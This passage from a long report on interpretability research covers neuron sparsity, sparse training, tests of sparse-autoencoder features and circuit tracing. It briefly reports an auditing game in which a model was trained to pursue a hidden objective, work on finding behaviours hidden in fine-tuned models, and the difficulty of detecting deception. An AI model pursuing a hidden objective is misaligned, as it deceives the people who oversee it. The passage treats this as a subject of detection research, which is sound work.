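Cammarata said he had found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, but the companion study's sparsity figures all come from the one Qwen model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They let each model's loss rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token.

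The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
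| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read a complete explanation of one token that involves 286,000 neurons, but explaining one aspect of the model's behaviour on that token may take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verb agreed with its subject.

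The group at inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test kept every neuron in the Qwen model's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router picks. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but the share is about 18% when the shared expert's neurons are counted too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same rise in loss. So the model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

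Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more specialised than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly geographical text, each neuron in that expert will appear to specialise in geography. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

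These results are unreviewed, and the data don't fully support the post's title, because a model could use many neurons per token even if each neuron had one clear function. The group has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure more directly.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Most of the argument so far concerns what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (23 November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows Program studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They put a neuron's output into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce.

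Shone and Dunlap try to answer three objections to neurons. The oldest is that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, so it looks polysemantic only if one ignores its output. An older automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Across their samples, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

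Shone and Dunlap found that when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This weakens another objection, that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons at different depths hard to compare. They confirmed the last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

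The 1% refers only to what a neuron writes on one occasion, so the "John" neuron passes even though its two triggers have nothing else in common. The neuron is still polysemantic for someone trying to predict when it will fire. The method also depends on the lens, so a neuron that changes how later layers process a sentence, without favouring any particular word, might be hard to read this way.

Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, is a better guide to whether reading neurons is useful. They chose neurons by their triggers and outputs and used them without further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had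 hidden in fine-tuned models. Neurons therefore seem most attractive when nobody has labelled examples of the problem, which was also the best argument for sparse autoencoders.

### What neurons leave out

Even a perfect description of every neuron would cover only the MLPs and leave out the attention heads, such as the one that brings "France" to the position where the model predicts "Paris".

Reading neurons would also leave the residual stream unexplained. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 neurons all write to a stream with only 1,600 dimensions. If she's right, researchers could read the neurons directly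 but would still need dictionaries or something similar for the stream that connects them. Her argument is partly theoretical, and she presents it as her current belief.

Nanda has pointed out a more general problem. Knowing what each neuron usually does doesn't guarantee knowing what a combination of neurons does. In a deliberately silly example he gave Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might belong to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Cammarata is more hopeful because each neuron's explanation has to fit with those of the neurons around it, so mistakes should become easier to notice as more neurons are explained. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but less with a rare combination that never came up while the neurons were being studied.

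### Training for sparse activations

The other way to avoid a dictionary is to change the model. The simplest change makes it more likely that only a few neurons fire at once. In 2022 Anthropic researchers tried this with a new activation function that lets strong neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer. The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%, with little or no loss of performance. But the researchers also found signs that the change had made other features harder to find.

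Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, explained why sparse activations alone may not be enough. Suppose a model has one spare neuron and two equally common contexts, one followed by the word "apple" and the other by "bridge". If the neuron fires in both, the model can give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it fires only before "apple", the loss there falls to nearly zero, but for "bridge" the model has to guess from the word's overall frequency. At one in 1,000, that costs 6.9, so the average is about 3.45. Training therefore prefers the polysemantic neuron, even though only one neuron is involved and nothing overlaps. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

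### Training with most weights at zero

In 2025 a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao made the connections sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

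The team tested the models on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. At similar prediction loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The model then produces the matching mark.

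Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal, and they used this flaw to make the model fail. Predicting a new failure from the mechanism is the kind of evidence that Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires, and studies of neurons and dictionaries seldom provide it so clearly.

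The OpenAI team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because chips gain little from scattered zeros. For a fixed size, making the weights sparser also reduces capability. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a very small number by current standards.

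A sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that people use. As a preliminary answer, the team trained "bridges" that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one at each layer. A researcher could then change a readable unit in the sparse model and see whether the translated change has the expected effect in the dense one. The earlier doubts about replacement models apply here too.

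### The path to 2030

Reading neurons is easier because it doesn't require training a second network, and the amount of labelling is manageable. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, compared with the 6.3 million features in the previous section's example. Developers of frontier models could probably produce descriptions for most strong activations well before 2030. Outsiders can already do this for open models.

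A sensible milestone would require neuron descriptions to make accurate predictions, not just cover a high percentage of neurons. The developer of a frontier-size model would fix its neuron descriptions in advance. An independent group would then choose new texts, including near misses and jailbreaks, and use the descriptions to predict the effects of switching off groups of neurons. Their predictions would have to beat those of someone who had read only the prompt. None of the teams above has forecast this. Judging from their results, success on single neurons looks likely by 2030, but success on combinations is uncertain because hardly any current evidence addresses them.

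For sparse training, the corresponding milestone would be a model that matches a useful dense model with at most ten times the compute, and whose circuits outsiders can confirm. The compute overhead estimated in 2025 would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100. At that overhead, even matching GPT-3 would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, although the actual figure should be lower because better training methods have since reduced what a dense model of that ability needs. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone will train a frontier model this way by 2030, though this too is an inference and not a published forecast. Small sparse models will probably be more useful as test cases, because researchers can know most of a circuit in advance and check whether their other tools find it.

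## Testing whether learned features are real and useful

Before relying on an SAE feature's label, an analyst should check five things:

1. The feature fires on what the label describes and on little else.
2. It doesn't stay silent on cases that the label covers.
3. A similar feature appears when someone trains the SAE again from another random seed.
4. The result is better than a random dictionary would give.
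5. Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as the label implies.

A feature that passes all five tests may still be less useful than a simpler tool. Comparing the two is a separate test, and SAEs have done worst on it.

### False alarms

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence that a feature's label is correct. Examples picked because they activate the feature are weak evidence. The label is better supported if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts, especially if these include near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

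Analysts can also score a feature on passages written for a different feature's label, where a specific feature should score low. *SAE-Audit* (2026) ran this test in a study of clinical-trial prediction. SAE features scored 2–4%, while random directions and the activation's own dimensions scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text. SAE features seem to be more specific than those alternatives, at least in this setting.

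### Missed cases

Barez and colleagues suggest that a feature active less than 0.01% of the time might count as dead, though they add that the threshold should vary. A fixed cutoff at that level would wrongly label as dead a good feature for something mentioned once in 50,000 tokens.

Other features cover less than their labels suggest. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. Barez and colleagues describe a "bank" feature that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement. It may instead split into features that detect the word "bank" in any context, from which the analyst learns little. An analyst who finds only one of the resulting features may also mistake it for the whole concept.

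Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for "starts with S" and a specific one for "snake". Both should fire on the word "snake". But training rewards the SAE for using few features, so it can add the "starts with S" direction to the "snake" feature and not use the general feature for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, so the problem doesn't show up in the training loss, yet anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S will miss "snake".

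To detect the problem, an analyst can train a probe to recognise words that start with S, then look for words where the probe responds strongly but the corresponding feature doesn't. If another feature active on those words points partly in the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the missing part. David Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024, found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity wasn't enough to fix it.

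### Wrong sparsity and leftover error

Limiting how many features can fire at once can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. Suppose "France" and "Paris" have perpendicular directions and usually occur together at strength 1, but the SAE may use only one feature. A pure "France" feature leaves the "Paris" part unexplained, for a squared error of 1. A feature pointing halfway between the two reconstructs both exactly. Training therefore favours the mixture, even though the model represents the two concepts in separate directions.

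Allowing an SAE to use too many features at once also causes problems, and nobody knows the right number for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on artificial data with 128 known features, a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

Whatever the setting, the SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained, and this can spoil an experiment. If a researcher switches off a feature and feeds the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, the model loses both the feature and everything the SAE failed to rebuild. Say the probability of "Paris" falls by eight points, but inserting the unedited reconstruction would already have lowered it by seven. (These figures are invented.) Most of the apparent effect then has nothing to do with the feature. The remedy is to change only the feature's own contribution:

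edited activation: x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z holds the original feature strengths and z′ the edited ones. The unexplained part of x stays where it was.

### Training again with another seed

If an SAE found the features a model uses, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in another. It counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

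Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. So a single run leaves out some features an analyst would want to see. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

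Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% and 42%, because they compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose had found overlap more.

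Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off features of each kind, removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire.

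The unstable features also spanned much the same region of activation space in each run. They may therefore be different sets of directions for the same region, much as two people can draw different axes on the same map. If so, researchers should sometimes analyze a group of directions together instead of a single feature.

None of this makes a stable feature a true one. Training may well arrive at the same mixture of "France" and "Paris" every time.

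### Random baselines

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high interpretability score is evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers so that nothing the models had learned remained, and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether marked words in a text had activated that feature.

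The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for small models. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that randomised models can score well because they still turn the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly.

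Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens than those in earlier layers, but random models didn't show this pattern. The experiment shows that a label can be accurate without describing anything the model learned, and later work hasn't overturned that. Because trained and random models differed, however, it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

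In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of SAEs with 73,728 features. One baseline kept the decoder directions random, a second let them move slightly from their random starting points, and a third kept the encoder random. The editing test measured whether changing features could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering its other attributes.

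| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fully random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fully random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The near-random decoder also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual tests can't establish whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

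However, the SAEs in the near-random baseline could still learn a lot. Their directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept's direction, and a 37-degree turn can raise that to about 0.6. The fully random decoder is a cleaner comparison. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing, though it matched it on one probing test.

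Two later studies fit this reading. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined six evaluations from SAEBench, a widely used suite of SAE tests, and reports that a random dictionary scored well below a trained one on all six. The random dictionary still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, so a careless reader could mistake it for a weak but working SAE. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports an ablation test in which a trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a near-random one by a factor of only 1.19.

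Researchers can apply the same check to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a way to detect the effects of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) through an SAE. When the researchers replaced the SAE's dictionary with a random one, the signal was just as strong. They tried only one random dictionary, but they stopped calling the result an SAE signature because of this test.

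### Changing the feature

Analysts often look for features that are active when a model does something, then steer or ablate those features to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a feature's activity on ordinary prompts doesn't in general determine the effect of editing it. Those prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which their activations differ, but an edit can push the activation in a different direction.

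They recommend estimating the effect of the edit itself:

estimated effect = average of Δ · ∇F

Δ is the change to the activation, and ∇F is the gradient, which measures how quickly the score for an answer rises in each direction. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

A feature can strongly alter a model's activation yet barely affect its output. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method based on activity selected 39 features. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, while ablating the top one barely changed it, despite altering the activation four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise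 or lower the answer's score in 91–97% of the cases where it had any effect. A linear probe was right in only 17–35% of those cases, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the probe used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fire earlier.

The gradient is a local estimate, so it becomes less reliable for large edits. A successful edit also does not prove that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a patch that changed the answer by activating a dormant pathway. The researchers could use the feature to control the model, but this did not show them what the model had been doing before the patch.

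### Comparisons with simpler tools

In early 2025 three groups compared SAEs with methods that need less compute on practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used 113 classification datasets under deliberately difficult conditions, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift in the type of text between training and testing. SAE probes did best on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each task, adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results.

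Other researchers had reported better results for SAE classifiers, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that those comparisons used a weak baseline that read only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni's group let the ordinary probe combine information from all the tokens, much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared.

AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested steering on two Gemma 2 models. Each method was scored from 0 to 2 on how well it brought a concept into the model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89. The best method that learns a steering direction averaged about 0.54, steering with the difference between average activations 0.24, and steering with SAE features 0.17.

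Part of that gap arose because AxBench chose each SAE feature by its label, which described what activated the feature. Dana Arad and colleagues later found that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that produce it in the output. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some supervised methods. Guo and colleagues' results support this finding. AxBench is still good evidence against steering with features chosen by label, but it understates how well steering can work with better-chosen features. Prompting remains the strongest baseline when the user can change the prompt.

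Google DeepMind's negative results of March 2025 came from a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The detector also had to work on kinds of request that were missing from its training data, including jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly. A probe on one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of request. Training the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently lost useful information.

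The team then cut back its work on SAEs. The test covered only one task, which suited probes because labelled examples were available. But the results of the later steering and language-control comparisons are mostly consistent with it, and both 2026 surveys recommend starting with a supervised method when the target is known.

### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that these contests are the wrong test, because all of them involve concepts the researchers already knew. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper, where they recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

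Their best evidence comes from HypotheSAEs, a method that trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, such as news headlines, and selects features that predict an outcome, such as clicks. A language model then turns those features into hypotheses that people can test on new data. On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods it was compared with, and it needed 10 to 100 times less computing than recent methods based on language models.

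That result is useful, but the discoveries are about headlines and readers. The features only have to predict something in the world, whether or not the model uses them in its own computations. The nearest test of claims about models is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams identified the objective. SAE features helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so we can't tell from the game how much the SAE contributed.

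Seed instability harms discovery less than it harms the other uses. If an analyst finds a fault using one run and confirms it by experiment, it hardly matters that the next run would have missed it. But an analyst who finds no sign of deception in one dictionary has learned very little, because another seed might have produced the relevant feature.

### The path to 2030

Synthetic benchmarks are the clearest way to measure progress, because the researcher creates the features and so knows which ones should be found. Korznikov and colleagues made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, which shows the task was possible. Three other well-regarded designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

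When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43% of the features and the other three methods recovered 7–9%. They mainly found the most common features, which is worrying for safety work because the feature of interest may be rare. But the features in this test occurred independently of one another, whereas real concepts are related. Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released a larger benchmark, SynthSAEBench, in 2026 to make the artificial data more realistic. Methods that do well on such a benchmark may still not do well on language models if its designers guessed wrong about how the models store concepts.

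Better training objectives could help with some of the defects. One method reviewed by Lamsiyah and colleagues sets target frequencies for groups of features. In a synthetic test, it recovered every feature when those targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they didn't, so the main difficulty becomes choosing the targets. Gerasimov and colleagues had more practical success in reducing the differences between SAEs trained from different random seeds. They pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable and rebuilt activations nearly as well, but the method requires training several SAEs to get one.

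A good milestone would have two parts. First, an SAE would recover at least 90% of the features in a synthetic benchmark with related features and realistic frequencies, including rare features, without researchers supplying the right sparsity. Second, independent auditors using the same type of SAE on a frontier-size model with several planted faults would find more of the faults than auditors given neurons, a random dictionary or only the ability to question the model. This milestone and the odds below are the author's inference, since none of these researchers has published a forecast for it. The first part could well happen by 2030, because researchers can test new objectives on artificial data with little compute. The second is less certain. A narrower use looks more likely than either, in which researchers generate hypotheses with SAEs and test them with probes and interventions.

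## Following a concept from layer to layer

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on layer 10 of a model and another on layer 11. "France" might be feature 4,112 in the first and feature 57,903 in the second, because the numbering is arbitrary. Matching the features is harder if the second SAE has also split the concept into "France the country" and "French people", which it may do even when the first has one feature for both. Over 32 layers, one concept can become dozens of features with no record of which belong together. Anyone explaining how the model gets from "France" to "Paris" needs that record, and also needs to know where the model computed something new and where it only carried "France" forward.

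### Matching features after training

The approach that takes the least compute is to keep the separate SAEs and match their features afterwards. Features can be matched by decoder direction, for example by pairing each feature in layer 10 with the feature in layer 11 whose direction has the highest cosine similarity. This works best between neighbouring layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and often leaves most directions unchanged.

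The other way is to compare which tokens the features fire on. Say the layer-10 feature fires on 100 tokens of a sample, the layer-11 feature on 120, and both on 90. At least one of them fires on 130 tokens, so the overlap is 90/130, or 69%. Co-activation can find a match even if the direction has changed, but it can also pair different concepts that usually occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

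Neither comparison works well when a concept splits, because a one-to-one match leaves out one of the pieces. A missing match is also hard to interpret, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer can differ in many of their features. A feature may therefore have no match at the next layer because of how the SAE was trained, not because the model dropped the concept. Errors also accumulate across layers. If each match is independently right 90% of the time, all 31 matches across 32 layers will be right only about 4% of the time (0.9³¹).

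### Training one dictionary for several layers

A multi-layer SAE uses the same encoder and decoder at every layer, so the feature for "France" has the same number throughout and doesn't need to be matched between layers. The shared SAEs that Ghilardi and colleagues trained to save compute work this way within each group of layers. This works only if a concept keeps roughly the same direction. If the direction changes, the SAE needs a second feature for the concept, and the two features have to be matched.

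A crosscoder drops that assumption. Each feature has one strength per token but a separate direction for each layer:

strengths: z = ReLU(sum over all layers ℓ of W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b)

reconstruction at layer ℓ: x̂(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) z + b(ℓ)

A crosscoder can therefore follow "France" as its direction changes from layer to layer. But it reads all the layers at once, including the later ones, so you can't tell from a feature's strength which layer computed the concept. That makes it better for listing a model's concepts than for explaining how one leads to another.

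Transcoders are better suited to explaining. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features in place of the neurons. Because it replaces the MLP's computation, a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature drives a later one. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also lets each feature write to its own layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, defined it as follows:

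features at layer ℓ: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

Training minimises the error in ŷ at every layer plus a sparsity penalty. If ten layers in a row strengthen the concept "France", one CLT feature can make all ten contributions.

### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

Features in the first of 32 layers need 32 decoder matrices, those in the second need 31, and so on down to one. The total is 32 × 33 / 2 = 528, compared with 32 for separate transcoders. With 65,536 features per layer and activations 4,096 numbers wide, each matrix has about 268 million entries, so the decoders alone have about 142 billion. That is nearly 18 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model under study.

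| Method, for 32 layers | Features in total | Encoder and decoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs or transcoders | 2.1 million | 17 billion |
| One multi-layer SAE | 65,536 | 0.5 billion |
| One crosscoder | 65,536 | 17 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 2.1 million | 150 billion |

By the six-operations rule used earlier, training this CLT on 4 billion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for CLTs on two Gemma 2 models, and the rule comes within about 6% of both. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on an H100 (an Nvidia AI chip). For the 9-billion-parameter model, training one with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,840 hours. At the same speed, this CLT would take about 2,000 hours to train, or $6,000 at $3 an hour.

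Many laboratories could afford that, but the figure excludes the cost of collecting the activations and of any failed runs. The hardware is also an obstacle. At two bytes each, 150 billion weights take up 300 gigabytes, so they need four H100s just to store them, and training keeps extra numbers for each weight. The chips must also exchange far more data than they would for separate transcoders.

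Ameisen and colleagues suggested several savings that they hadn't tried:

- Skipping the decoders of inactive features could cut the arithmetic by up to half the number of layers, or 16-fold here.
- Dividing the decoder among chips by output dimension would let them exchange only the active features.
- Features could share one linear map for each pair of layers instead of each having its own direction for every later layer. In the worked example, that would need 496 maps of 4,096 × 4,096 plus one ordinary decoder per layer, about 17 billion weights instead of 142 billion.

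The last of these would save the most memory, but it works only if concepts change direction together from one layer to the next. A CLT may also need fewer features than separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than separate transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

### Tracing a rhyme

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers used CLTs to trace how a model reaches a particular output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, using a CLT with 30 million features. In one case, the model was asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether it chose "rabbit" when it reached the end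 of the line or earlier.

The tracing has five steps:

1. Build a replacement model by substituting the CLT's predicted outputs for the MLPs.
2. Correct it for this one prompt. At each layer and token, the researchers add back whatever the CLT failed to reproduce, as an "error node". They also freeze attention, so that each head gives every position the same weight as in the original run, and they freeze the rescaling in layer normalisation. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output, but only because the corrections force it to.
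3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge's value is the source feature's strength multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. If a rhyme feature has strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "rabbit", it contributes 2 (invented numbers). With attention and rescaling frozen, these contributions add up to the target's total input.
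4. Prune the graph and group similar features by hand. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Change the features in the original model and see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

In the couplet, features on "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated "rabbit" and "habit" features on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" earlier in that line.

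The interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". Steering towards "green" affected the last word only when they steered at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the CLT had no features for some of the words the model planned.

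### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement model is also far from a perfect copy. Before any corrections, the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model matched the original's next token 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text was probably higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ablations' effects on other features. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but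 much worse over many layers, a serious weakness in a method for following concepts through a model.

Frozen attention causes some of the failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why a head attended to that word, which is the interesting part of an induction circuit. A fuller graph would have to score pairs of features, because attention depends on a query and a key together. With about 100 active features at each position, each head would have 10,000 feature pairs to score for every pair of positions.

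Error nodes hide other steps. When the model refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. Overly specific features also make it hard to compare prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

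The cross-layer design can mislead. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced the chain to features in layer 1, which is much easier to read. A plausible reason for the repetition is that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a concept fades in relative terms unless later layers strengthen it. But the separate transcoders also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the CLT graph left out this interaction. If the original model works that way, the CLT's simpler account is wrong.

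### Replications and automation

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method two months later. The software, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs for open models and lets users change features to test them. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work, as they report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

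*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an extension that tries to automate the slow step of interpreting and grouping features. The system runs a set of related prompts and uses the features' responses to interpret the graph. The paper reports medium confidence in its results for short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, and low confidence that they carry over to long reasoning or larger models. The developer had not yet run the steering and ablation tests that would show whether the groups affect the model's behavior.

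### Reading every layer in words

A lens turns the residual stream at any layer into a ranking of words from the model's vocabulary. Since the words are the same at every layer, there is nothing to match. The three main lenses differ in how they convert an intermediate vector h into the form that the model's last matrix, W_U, can read:

logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

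Jacobian lens: softmax(W_U norm(J h))

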